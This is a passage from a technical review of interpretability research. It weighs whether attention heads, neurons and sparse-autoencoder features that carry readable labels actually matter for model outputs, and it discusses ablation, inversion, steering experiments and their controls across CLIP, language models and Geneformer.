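That conclusion is convincing for these three datasets. Pruning the high-scoring heads also caused the larger accuracy loss per head in 16 of the 18 comparisons on them. On the other four datasets, it did so in 14 of the 22 comparisons in which both kinds of pruning lowered accuracy. The equal-number test therefore covers the datasets on which the score already did best and omits CIFAR-10, where it did worst.

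### Why larger models lose less

Both ViT-L-14 models lost relatively little accuracy on most datasets, even though they had the most high-scoring heads to prune. One possible reason is redundancy among the heads. To test this, Madasu and colleagues defined a concentrated concept ratio, which Thoughtworks gives as

CCR = (number of concepts that appear in more than one high-scoring head) / (number of high-scoring heads)

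The ratio was lower in larger models. Thoughtworks concludes that these models are robust because they spread information over many heads, not because they duplicate it.

But the ratio counts shared concepts, not how many heads share each one. In ViT-L-14-OpenAI, nine of the 16 high-scoring heads have the label "Locations" and two have the label "Objects". That makes two shared concepts and a ratio of 2 / 16 = 0.125. In ViT-B-16-OpenAI, two of the ten high-scoring heads have the label "Visual" and two have "Settings", for a ratio of 2 / 10 = 0.2. The larger model gets the lower ratio even though more than half of its high-scoring heads share a single label. Those nine heads could therefore be redundant with one another despite the low ratio.

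The nine heads labeled "location" aren't necessarily redundant, since one might respond to deserts and another to city streets. Pruning them one at a time and then together would show whether some can compensate for the loss of others.

### Unequal depth

Matching the number of heads leaves another difference between the groups. In ViT-B-16-LAION, six of the 13 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, but none of the six low-scoring heads are. Adding up the lists for all six models gives 80 heads at each depth:

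| Layer | Heads that score 5 | Heads that score 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | 12 (15%) | 13 (16%) |
| Third from last | 17 (21%) | 8 (10%) |
| Second from last | 22 (28%) | 7 (9%) |
| Last | 28 (35%) | 8 (10%) |

The share of heads with the top score more than doubles over the last four layers. This may be because TextSpan describes a head by projecting its output straight into the space where CLIP compares images with texts. A last-layer head writes almost directly to that space, so text descriptions should fit it well.

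A head three layers earlier also supplies information to later heads and MLP blocks, which may read it along directions that don't correspond to any text. If TextSpan projects that information directly into the output space, its descriptions may be jumbled even if the head does a clear and important job for later layers. CCS may therefore partly measure how directly a head writes to the output. Removing heads that write more directly could also cause more damage, in which case depth would be a common cause of high scores and large pruning effects.

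In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues found evidence that last-layer heads matter more. They suppressed each of the 144 heads in a base-size version of Chinese-CLIP, a CLIP model trained on Chinese text, by cutting the head's attention to the image patches to a tenth and giving the class token more weight to make up the difference. They then used the model to find pictures from captions and measured mean recall, the share of captions for which the right picture was among the top 1, 5 or 10 results, averaged over those three cut-offs.

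Without suppression, mean recall was 79.9%. Suppressing a single head lowered it by more than one percentage point for seven of the 12 heads in the last layer, but for only four of the 132 heads in the other layers. These results cover one model and one task, and the intervention is milder than zeroing a head. Still, a score that favoured last-layer heads for any reason would predict damage well in this model.

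The layers of the pruned heads could explain much of the result even in ViT-B-16-OpenAI, the clearest success. Six of its ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer, compared with one of its four low-scoring heads. On Food-101, the average loss per head is 1.24 points for the high-scoring group and 0.34 for the low-scoring group, a ratio of 3.6. If, as an extreme case, only last-layer heads mattered, the loss per last-layer head would be 12.38 / 6 ≈ 2.06 points in the high-scoring group and 1.37 in the low-scoring group, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

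However, depth doesn't explain every result. In ViT-B-16-LAION, pruning the six low-scoring heads hurt performance on CIFAR-10 more than pruning the 13 high-scoring ones, even though none of the six is in the last layer.

In two of the models, the high-scoring and low-scoring heads happen to be at fairly similar depths. In ViT-B-32-OpenAI, half of each group is in the last layer. The loss per head is larger for the high-scoring group on all seven datasets, though the difference ranges from almost nothing on CIFAR-10 (0.55 points against 0.52) to about threefold on Food-101 and Country-211. This is the best evidence in the published results that CCS identifies important heads for reasons other than depth. But the low-scoring group has only four heads, so one unusual head could change the result.

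The results for the other model, ViT-B-32-datacomp, provide no such support. About 36% of its high-scoring heads and 38% of its low-scoring heads are in the last layer, and pruning the high-scoring heads reduces accuracy more per head on only three of the seven datasets. This model is also a poor test because its accuracy before pruning is below 5% on two of the datasets, so pruning can reduce it only slightly there.

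A control that draws random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of a head's depth from the effect of its readability, as it does in studies of language models. Madasu and colleagues say their control heads were equal in number but don't mention matching them by layer. Such matching is practical in CLIP. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) removed four late heads from a ViT-L-14 model, then repeated the experiment ten times with random heads from the same layers.

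Comparing all the scores within each layer would be even better. Madasu and colleagues pruned only heads at the two extremes of the score, which leaves out more than half of the heads in every model. If CCS measures importance, heads that score 4 should matter more than heads that score 2 in the same layer.

### Heads that matter but do harm

A head can have a large effect on the output by making it worse. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, suppressing one head in the last layer lowered mean recall by 3.7 points, the largest drop for any head. Suppressing another head in the same layer produced the largest gain, 1.2 points, from 79.9% to 81.1%.

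The best of 144 results will look good partly by chance. Lin and colleagues therefore suppressed all the heads that had seemed harmful individually and tested the model on new pictures. Mean recall rose from 81.1% to 82.6%, so the gain was not just luck. They also developed two automatic searches for the best set of heads to suppress. One typically chose 30% to 40% of all heads, and the largest improvement from either was 11.1 points.

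Whether the chosen heads do harm depends on the task. In a base-size CLIP model, suppressing them raised the share of correct first results from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural pictures such as photographs, but lowered it from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text. The search used only captioned photographs, so it may have discarded heads that help with text. Lin and colleagues didn't score the heads for readability, so their results don't show whether the harmful ones are easy to describe.

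Gandelsman and colleagues chose which heads to remove by their descriptions. They used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes water birds and land birds onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify water birds on land because it relies on the background. They replaced the direct contributions of all the location heads in ViT-L-14 with their averages, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they did the same to ten random heads, the best of five attempts reached 57.7%. The location heads strongly influenced the answers, as one would expect from their labels, but that influence was harmful in this task.

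Pruning heads by CCS also raised accuracy in some cases. On Oxford-pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, both ViT-L-14 models became more accurate after pruning. Removing the high-scoring heads from ViT-L-14-LAION raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 56.12%, and removing the low-scoring heads instead raised it to 57.16%.

The heads CLIP needs for accuracy also contribute to social bias, which is the "paradox" in Madasu's title. Madasu and colleagues gave CLIP neutral prompts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist", and checked which people's pictures matched best. Their measure, MaxSkew, is high when one race or gender is heavily over-represented among the top matches. On FairFace, a dataset of faces, pruning the high-scoring heads of ViT-B-16-OpenAI lowered MaxSkew for race from 64.61 to 55.55.

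Many of the other changes were small, and in two cases skew increased. On FairFace, race skew in ViT-L-14-OpenAI rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75. On a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, gender skew in ViT-B-16-OpenAI rose from 0.81 to 2.03. Madasu and colleagues compared the pruned models only with the originals, not with models that had lost random or low-scoring heads. Pruning might reduce skew simply by making CLIP's matches less accurate, since a model that ranked pictures at random would not consistently favour any group. The results are therefore weak evidence that readable heads in particular cause the bias.

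Yasser and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a link between particular heads and bias, though they chose the heads by how closely their outputs matched descriptions of gender, not by CCS. They tested CLIP on recognising 42 occupations in photographs and measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if CLIP's predictions for people in the same occupation don't depend on gender and 1 if they depend on it completely. Averaging out the four heads lowered it from 0.381 to 0.362, while accuracy rose by 0.42%. Averaging out random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The reduction is small, and it may be overstated because they used the same measure of bias to set the thresholds for choosing heads. They also warn against removing heads to correct a model, because neutralising a head that favours one group can shift CLIP's predictions towards another.

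## Removing labelled heads and neurons from other transformers

The high-scoring heads in CLIP tended to be in later layers than the low-scoring ones, so depth may explain part of the damage from pruning them. Some studies of other transformers avoid this problem by taking their controls from the same layers as the heads or neurons they test. Researchers have tried to connect a head's role with its importance since at least 2019, when two teams removed heads from translation models.

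### Specialised heads and spare heads

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models with 48 attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. They first estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preferred next word, without removing any heads. They then looked for roles, mainly among the heads with the highest estimates. Positional heads attended mainly to a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads linked words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between such words. In each model, one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

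Voita and colleagues then continued training with a penalty on the number of active heads. On one dataset, this removed 38 of the 48 heads and lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality that runs from 0 to 100, by only 0.15. On another, a model with 17 heads left still had heads for every role they had identified. They concluded that the heads with clear roles were the most important.

However, Voita and colleagues had chosen which roles to look for by examining heads that already seemed important. A head with any other role would have counted as having none, even if people could easily recognise that role. Some roles also moved during pruning, as positional heads began to track grammar too, so the surviving heads were not quite the same as the ones they had labelled.

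Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. When they removed the 96 encoder heads of an English-to-French model one at a time, only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53, from 36.05. They could remove 20% of all the translation model's heads, and 40% of the heads in the language model BERT, with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply when they removed more.

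Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the model's error was to them, not by readability. They found that removing a single head usually has little effect, so a null result for one labelled head is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the most attention often had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter then distinguished plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which describe what the model uses. An attention map can be plausible without being faithful, and so can the label on a head. Kadem and Zheng conclude that researchers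 need to intervene to test what attention maps suggest.

### Heads that write in the words of a concept

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, ran such a test with well-matched controls. Their score uses the fact that a language model has a direction for each token in its vocabulary. The further a token's final vector points along the direction for "France", the more likely the model is to write "France" next. To score a head for countries, they collect its outputs on many questions, keep only the directions for country names, and repeat three steps, typically 50 times:

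- Find the country direction that best matches what is left of the outputs across all the questions.
- Fit the outputs as closely as possible using all the directions chosen so far.
- Subtract the fit from the outputs.

The score is the share of the variance in the head's outputs that the final fit explains. If the fit leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, the head scores 0.6. The method resembles TextSpan, which also picks one direction at a time, but here researchers choose the concept first and then rank all the heads by it.

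Basile and colleagues then multiply the outputs of the top heads by −1, so that a head that pushed the model towards "France" now pushes it away. This changes the residual stream twice as much as zeroing the head would, and can reveal redundant components that ablation misses. Zeroing one unit of the two-unit dog detector changed no labels, but inverting u1 gives −1 + 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 for dogs, so the network misses every dog. Inversion therefore measures how strongly a head can influence the output, not whether the model depends on it.

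As controls, they inverted ten random sets of heads, leaving out any heads they had identified as specialised. Each set had the same number of heads in each layer as the tested set, so neither the number of heads nor their depth can explain a difference. They did not match the sets on the size of the heads' outputs, though, and inverting a large output changes more than inverting a small one.

Basile and colleagues ran their main test on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using trivia questions, about 6% of which have a country as the answer. They scored the heads on one set of questions and tested the model on another. Inverting 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered performance on the country questions. Performance on other questions declined more gradually as they inverted more heads, and inverting random heads had no significant effect.

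They also tried a simpler score, based on the logit lens, that measures how much a head's output directly favours country names on average. Inverting the heads selected with this score hurt performance on the country questions and the other questions equally. The heads selected with either score mattered for answering questions, but only those selected with the variance score mattered especially for questions about countries.

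In a second experiment, they ranked Mistral's heads by toxic words taken from the model's own responses. They then counted how many of its new responses a separate classifier judged to be toxic, on prompts from two collections, RealToxicityPrompts and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). A value of 1 means as many toxic responses as before the intervention:

| Prompts | Heads inverted | Variance score | Logit lens | Random heads |
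|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Inverting 32 selected heads reduced the number of toxic responses on RealToxicityPrompts to 0.66 times the original, while inverting random heads raised it to 1.13 times. Inverting the selected heads also reduced the frequency of toxic words that had not been used to select them.

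A drop in toxic words could simply mean the model had stopped writing sensibly. An experiment with LLaVA, a model that describes images, suggests this kind of intervention can be more precise. Inverting 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater".

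### Gene-regulation heads in Geneformer

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) obtained nearly the opposite result with Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. Geneformer's tokens are genes, and biologists have hoped that strong attention between two genes means that one regulates the other.

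The version that Kendiukhov tested has 324 heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. Kendiukhov scored each head by how well its attention weights separated gene pairs with a known regulatory link, listed in the TRRUST database, from other pairs. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen linked pair ranks above a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The top five heads scored 0.70 to 0.75, and the average was 0.58.

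The test of importance used 280 laboratory experiments, each of which had suppressed one gene in a line of human cells. The task was to predict from attention weights which other genes would change their activity. The intact model had an AUROC of 0.704. Kendiukhov then zeroed different sets of heads:

| Heads removed | Change in AUROC | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Less than 0.001 | No |
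| Top 10 | 0.0000 | No |
| Top 20 | −0.0003 | No |
| Top 50 | −0.0021 | No |
| Bottom 5 | +0.0025 | Yes |
| Bottom 10 | +0.0030 | No |
| Random 10 | −0.0029 | Yes |
| Random 20 | −0.0071 | Yes |
| Random 50 | −0.0002 | No |
| All 18 in layer 14 | 0.0000 | No |

Removing 20 random heads did more damage than removing the 50 heads that best recovered gene regulation. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones and that the relevant information is spread redundantly across the network. Two other interventions gave similar results. Making the top five or ten heads attend equally to all genes changed AUROC by less than 0.001, while the same change to ten random heads lowered it by 0.0032. Removing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 had no effect, while removing the one in layer 8 lowered AUROC by 0.0053.

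The results for random heads are inconsistent, however. Removing 20 did the most damage of any condition, but removing 50 did almost nothing. In an earlier round of the experiment, only one of three random sets caused a significant drop. All the changes are tiny. The largest, from 0.704 to 0.697, is only about 3% of the model's advantage over guessing.

The changes of exactly zero suggest another problem. The starting value of 0.704 is the AUROC that Kendiukhov reports for the attention weights of layer 13. If the test used those weights throughout, removing anything the network computes later could not change the result, which would explain the zeros for the heads in layer 14 and the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15. The layers that recover known regulation best are also mostly late, so many top-scoring heads may come too late to affect the test. By contrast, about 14 of 20 random heads would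 come before layer 13, because 13 of the 18 layers do (the numbering starts at 0). The difference between regulatory and random heads may therefore depend on where Kendiukhov measured the effect rather than on what the heads do.

A check in the same study supports this reading. To confirm that the interventions had an effect, Kendiukhov measured how much they changed the model's own output. Intervening on the regulatory heads changed it 23 times as much as intervening on the same number of random heads. If functional importance means the effect on the output, the readable heads were much more important than the random ones, although their late position could also explain the difference.

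The task was also poorly suited to showing whether the heads matter. Cell-to-cell variation in a gene's activity was a far better predictor than attention of which genes would change, with an AUROC of 0.881. Adding attention weights to such simple statistics did not improve the predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using attention to predict the effects of suppressing genes, but weak evidence about which heads Geneformer relies on.

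### Neurons for word senses

The same kind of comparison is possible for individual neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, scored MLP neurons by how well they distinguish two meanings of a word, such as a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Their sense selectivity index is

SSI = |μ_A − μ_B| / σ

where μ_A and μ_B are the neuron's average activations on sentences with each meaning, and σ is the standard deviation within the two groups of sentences. A neuron that averages 5 on one meaning and 2 on the other, with a standard deviation of 1, has an index of 3. Ait Hou and Hwa call neurons sense-selective if the index is above 2, which is true of fewer than 1% of them. Sense-blind neurons have an index below 0.5 but above-median activation.

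They mean-ablated each group at the position of the word, using equal numbers of neurons in each layer, and measured the change in next-token probabilities by KL divergence. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the probabilities three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random ones. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1.

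The absolute effects were small in all the models, with KL divergences between about 0.0001 and 0.001, far below the 0.7 that Shilov and colleagues require to call a group necessary. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that they removed only about 50 neurons out of 3,000 to 20,000. Their control neurons match the removed ones in number and layer, but not in how far each activation is from its average, which determines how much mean ablation changes it.

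They also tested whether the neurons affect the right meaning. For 53 words, they ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text:

| Neurons ablated | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
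| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The labels correctly predict which meaning ablation harms. Ait Hou and Hwa report that ablating sense-selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones, where specificity is the difference between the effects on the two meanings. Most of that comes from sense B, where the ratio is about 10.5, compared with 2.8 for sense A. Only the result for sense B clearly stands out from the random control. For sense A, ablating random neurons changed perplexity by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from ablating sense-A-selective neurons, though in the opposite direction.

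### Neurons for languages and school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, used the same method on two kinds of label and got very different results. They compared neurons for four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) with neurons for four subject areas (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). They used three models from different families, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

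For each neuron, they divided its average activation on one domain by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron with averages of 7, 1, 1 and 1 has a share of 0.7 for the first domain, and a neuron with equal averages has a share of 0.25 for each. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.6 for one kind of text. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share that high for a subject.

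They then zeroed the 2% of neurons with the highest shares for each domain, measured the increase in error, and subtracted the increase from zeroing the same number of random neurons. They measured error in nats, and each extra nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. Removing the neurons for one kind of text raised the error on that text by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats, depending on the model, and hardly changed it on the others. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons raised the error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, making the correct token more than 5,000 times less likely, and raised the error on English text by 0.013 nats.

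Subject neurons had no such specific effect. Removing them hurt the intended subject at most 2.4 times as much as it hurt other subjects on average. A simple probe could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations with over 85% accuracy, even though the model had no separate group of neurons for each subject that researchers could remove. Armstrong and colleagues think the lack of separate groups reflects the training data. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so they train largely different neurons, while biology and physics questions use much of the same English vocabulary.

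The small damage to other languages follows partly from how the score is defined. A neuron with a high share for Chinese is much less active on English text, so zeroing it can't change the model's performance on English much. The large damage to Chinese doesn't follow from the score in the same way, although the random neurons were probably less active on Chinese. Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers and the controls were not matched for depth, but depth alone would not explain why English was unaffected.

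Even these labels were incomplete. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English neurons left accuracy 13.3 points below the same control in one model, 2 points below it in another, and 1.3 points above it in the third. Going by the labels, one would expect the English neurons to matter more.

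How selectivity is measured may also matter. A popular score, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), is used to find neurons that are active much more often in one language than in others. Armstrong and colleagues report an earlier finding that intervening on neurons chosen by LAPE had almost no language-specific effect. *CRANE* (2026) instead defines a neuron as language-specific if intervening on it harms performance in one language more than in others. This avoids inferring importance from activity, but a score defined by damage can't be used to test whether activity indicates importance.

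### Changes of script and word order

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used LAPE to study what language neurons respond to. They found that Hindi written in the Latin alphabet activated a largely different set of language neurons from Hindi in its own script. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the set much less.

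They then tested which neurons matter in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. For the script experiment, they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages from the other language, Hindi or English. For the word-order experiment, they set the activations to zero. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its original value:

| Text | Neurons changed | Perplexity | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
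| English | Active in both scripts | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| English | Active only in native script | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| Hindi | Active in both scripts | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | Active only in native script | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| English | Active in either word order | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| English | Active only in normal order | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Hindi | Active in either word order | 2.79 | 1.06 |
| Hindi | Active only in normal order | 1.08 | 0.95 |

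Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons that stay active when the surface form of the text changes matter most. The word-order results support this, especially for Hindi. The script results are evidence against it, because changing the neurons tied to one script had much larger effects than changing those active in both. Even the value of 0.31 for Hindi indicates disruption, since perplexity fell because the model had switched to writing fluent English.

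Verma and colleagues also trained probes to predict properties of each language, such as its family, grammar and sound system, from the neurons' activations. The probes did best with the neurons active in both scripts, which had the smaller effects on the output. In the word-order experiment, the probes did about equally well with neurons active in either order and neurons active only in normal order, although removing those active in either order did more harm. The neurons with more readable linguistic information did not have the larger effects in either experiment.

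### What separates the successes from the failures

Scores predict damage better when they match what the tested task requires. Basile and colleagues chose heads by the words that the model had to produce, and the damage was mostly limited to tasks that use those words. In LLaVA, inverting the 16 heads that scored highest for traffic sign names reduced accuracy on traffic signs to 1% of its original value, but left accuracy on handwritten digits at 94% and on textures at 96%. Inverting the heads for handwritten digits reduced accuracy on photographed house numbers to 43% and on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, to 53%, but left accuracy on satellite images at 90% or more.

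How important a head seems can depend on the task. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies four first-layer heads whose removal lowered accuracy on one test from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four control heads from the same layer had almost no effect. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads raised the model's loss from 1.706 to 1.823, and removing the control heads raised it almost as much, to 1.802.

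A head's label can also seem to match a task that depends mainly on other heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that learning a pattern from examples in a prompt depends mainly on function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples demonstrate. These heads overlap little with induction heads, which also look suited to such learning because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

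A component's distance from the output can distort these comparisons in either direction. Late heads affect the output more directly, but they can't affect anything the network computes before them, as Geneformer probably illustrates. Basile et al. and Ait Hou and Hwa both took their controls from the same layers and still found larger effects for readable components, so depth can't account for all the positive results. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) and *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) also match their control heads by layer.

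Redundancy can hide the importance of readable components when researchers remove too few of them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing the four heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6, while removing them together lowered it by 69.2. In LLaVA, inverting 16 heads had little effect on texture recognition, but inverting 32 had a large effect. *Refit the Probe* reports that removing the one direction in activation space that a probe uses leaves other copies of the same information, so the model may seem not to need that information. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes a coding mistake that is easy to make and can also produce misleading results, because it removes a mixture of many heads' outputs instead of a single head's.

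The effect of model size on the relationship is less clear. In Ait Hou and Hwa's study, the advantage of sense-selective neurons over controls shrank in larger models, but they removed about 50 neurons from every model, which is 1.6% of a layer in GPT-2 and only 0.24% of one in Pythia-12B. In Armstrong and colleagues' study, the damage from removing language neurons grew from 1.82 nats in the smallest model to 3.37 in the largest. They always removed 2% of all neurons, about 5,000 in the smallest model and 9,200 in the largest, but their three models come from different families, so something other than size may explain the trend. Basile and colleagues found similar results in image-and-text models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which suggests that readable heads can still have large, specific effects at that scale.

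## Automated scores and steering in sparse autoencoders

An SAE usually has thousands of features, so researchers rely on language models to describe and score them. Researchers usually test a feature's influence by steering with it instead of removing it. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether higher scores go with better steering, and found only a weak association across 90 SAEs.

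### How an SAE is trained and how steering is scored

The basic training loss of an SAE rewards a close approximation of the model's activations and penalises the total size of the feature activations. A larger penalty leaves fewer features active at a time but makes the approximation worse. Some newer designs set the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token.

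This loss does not include the model's output. A feature can lower the loss by capturing a common pattern in the activations, even if no later layer uses that pattern. Training therefore favours features that reconstruct activations sparsely, whether or not they are useful for steering.

To steer with a feature, Wang and colleagues add its direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

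x_steered = x + α m v

Here v is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1; m is a scale, such as the feature's maximum activation; and α is the strength of the intervention. If m is 20 and α is 0.5, steering adds 10v.

They score the resulting text with the method of AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering. A language model rates the text 0, 1 or 2 on each of three questions: whether it contains the feature's concept (C), whether it follows the user's instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

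score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while a single 0 makes the whole score 0. If the steering is too weak, the concept never appears, and if it is too strong, the model may repeat one word endlessly. Either failure gives a score of 0. For each feature, the researchers tried six steering strengths on five instructions, then scored the best one on five other instructions.

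### Ninety SAEs compared

Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on a middle layer of each of three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 30 covered every combination of five architectures and six sparsity levels, which ranged from about 50 to 820 active features per token, out of roughly 16,000. For each SAE, they computed automated interpretability scores for 1,000 features and steered with 100 of them.

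They measured the association with Kendall's tau, which is based on pairs. There are 4,005 ways to pick two of the 90 SAEs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

so the share of pairs that agree is (1 + τ) / 2. The result was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. In other words, the more interpretable of two SAEs steers better about 65% of the time, with an interval of 58% to 71%. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

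The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| Active features per token | Tau | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so a tau between about −0.37 and 0.37 would be unsurprising even if the two scores were unrelated. Only the figure for the sparsest SAEs clearly differs from zero. Each row also mixes three language models. If one model's SAEs are both easier to describe and easier to steer with, that alone would produce some agreement between the scores.

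Sparsity could be a common cause here, as depth could be for CLIP's heads. Each of the six rows compares SAEs of similar sparsity, and the average tau in these rows is only 0.17 (interval −0.03 to 0.36), so sparsity may well account for part of the overall association.

How the steering score works may explain another part. The judge checks the steered output for the concept given in the feature's automated description. If that description is wrong, the feature gets a low interpretability score. It will probably get a low steering score too, even if steering it has a strong effect, because the judge is looking for the wrong concept.

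Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best. They amplified one feature at a time, measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features with the largest changes in either direction. This selection more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

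After this selection, the association with interpretability disappeared (tau = −0.069, interval −0.202 to 0.067). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features. But this tau relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain from the selection, not to its final steering score, which can rank SAEs differently. Suppose selection raises a less readable SAE from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more readable one from 0.2 to 0.4. The more readable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% instead of 200%. The interpretability score also describes the whole SAE, not just the selected features. So the result shows only that more readable SAEs don't benefit more from careful selection.

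All of these figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the more readable of two features in the same SAE has the larger effect. It could even have the smaller one, as in the layers of Amjad's image classifiers. Also, steering tests whether a feature is sufficient to produce a concept, not whether the model needs the feature in normal use.

### Features that read and features that write

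Comparisons of individual features show why a good description can fail to predict a feature's effect. The description usually comes from the texts that activate the feature, but the feature can promote something different from what it responds to. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure what a feature responds to and what it promotes separately. They start by projecting the feature's direction directly onto the model's vocabulary, a method known as the logit lens, and taking the 20 tokens it most favours.

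The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction. The score is the rise in

(1 − r / V) × p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. A feature that makes one of its tokens very likely to come next has a score close to 1.

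One feature in the eighth layer of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it has no visible effect, and strong steering makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

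Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and features in between were mostly low on both. Much of the contrast between the scores therefore follows depth, so it doesn't show that they conflict within a layer.

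They then steered with each feature and counted how often its 20 tokens appeared in the text. Across all features, the tokens appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text on average. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Some of this gain comes from depth, because features in later layers averaged about 0.8 even without filtering. But filtering by output score also selected better features within those layers.

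This success is partly due to the output score and the count using the same 20 tokens. AxBench offers a more independent check, because its judge looks for the concept instead of particular tokens. On a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions, selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the lower SAE scores that AxBench had reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in AxBench's tests. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can nevertheless outperform simple baselines.

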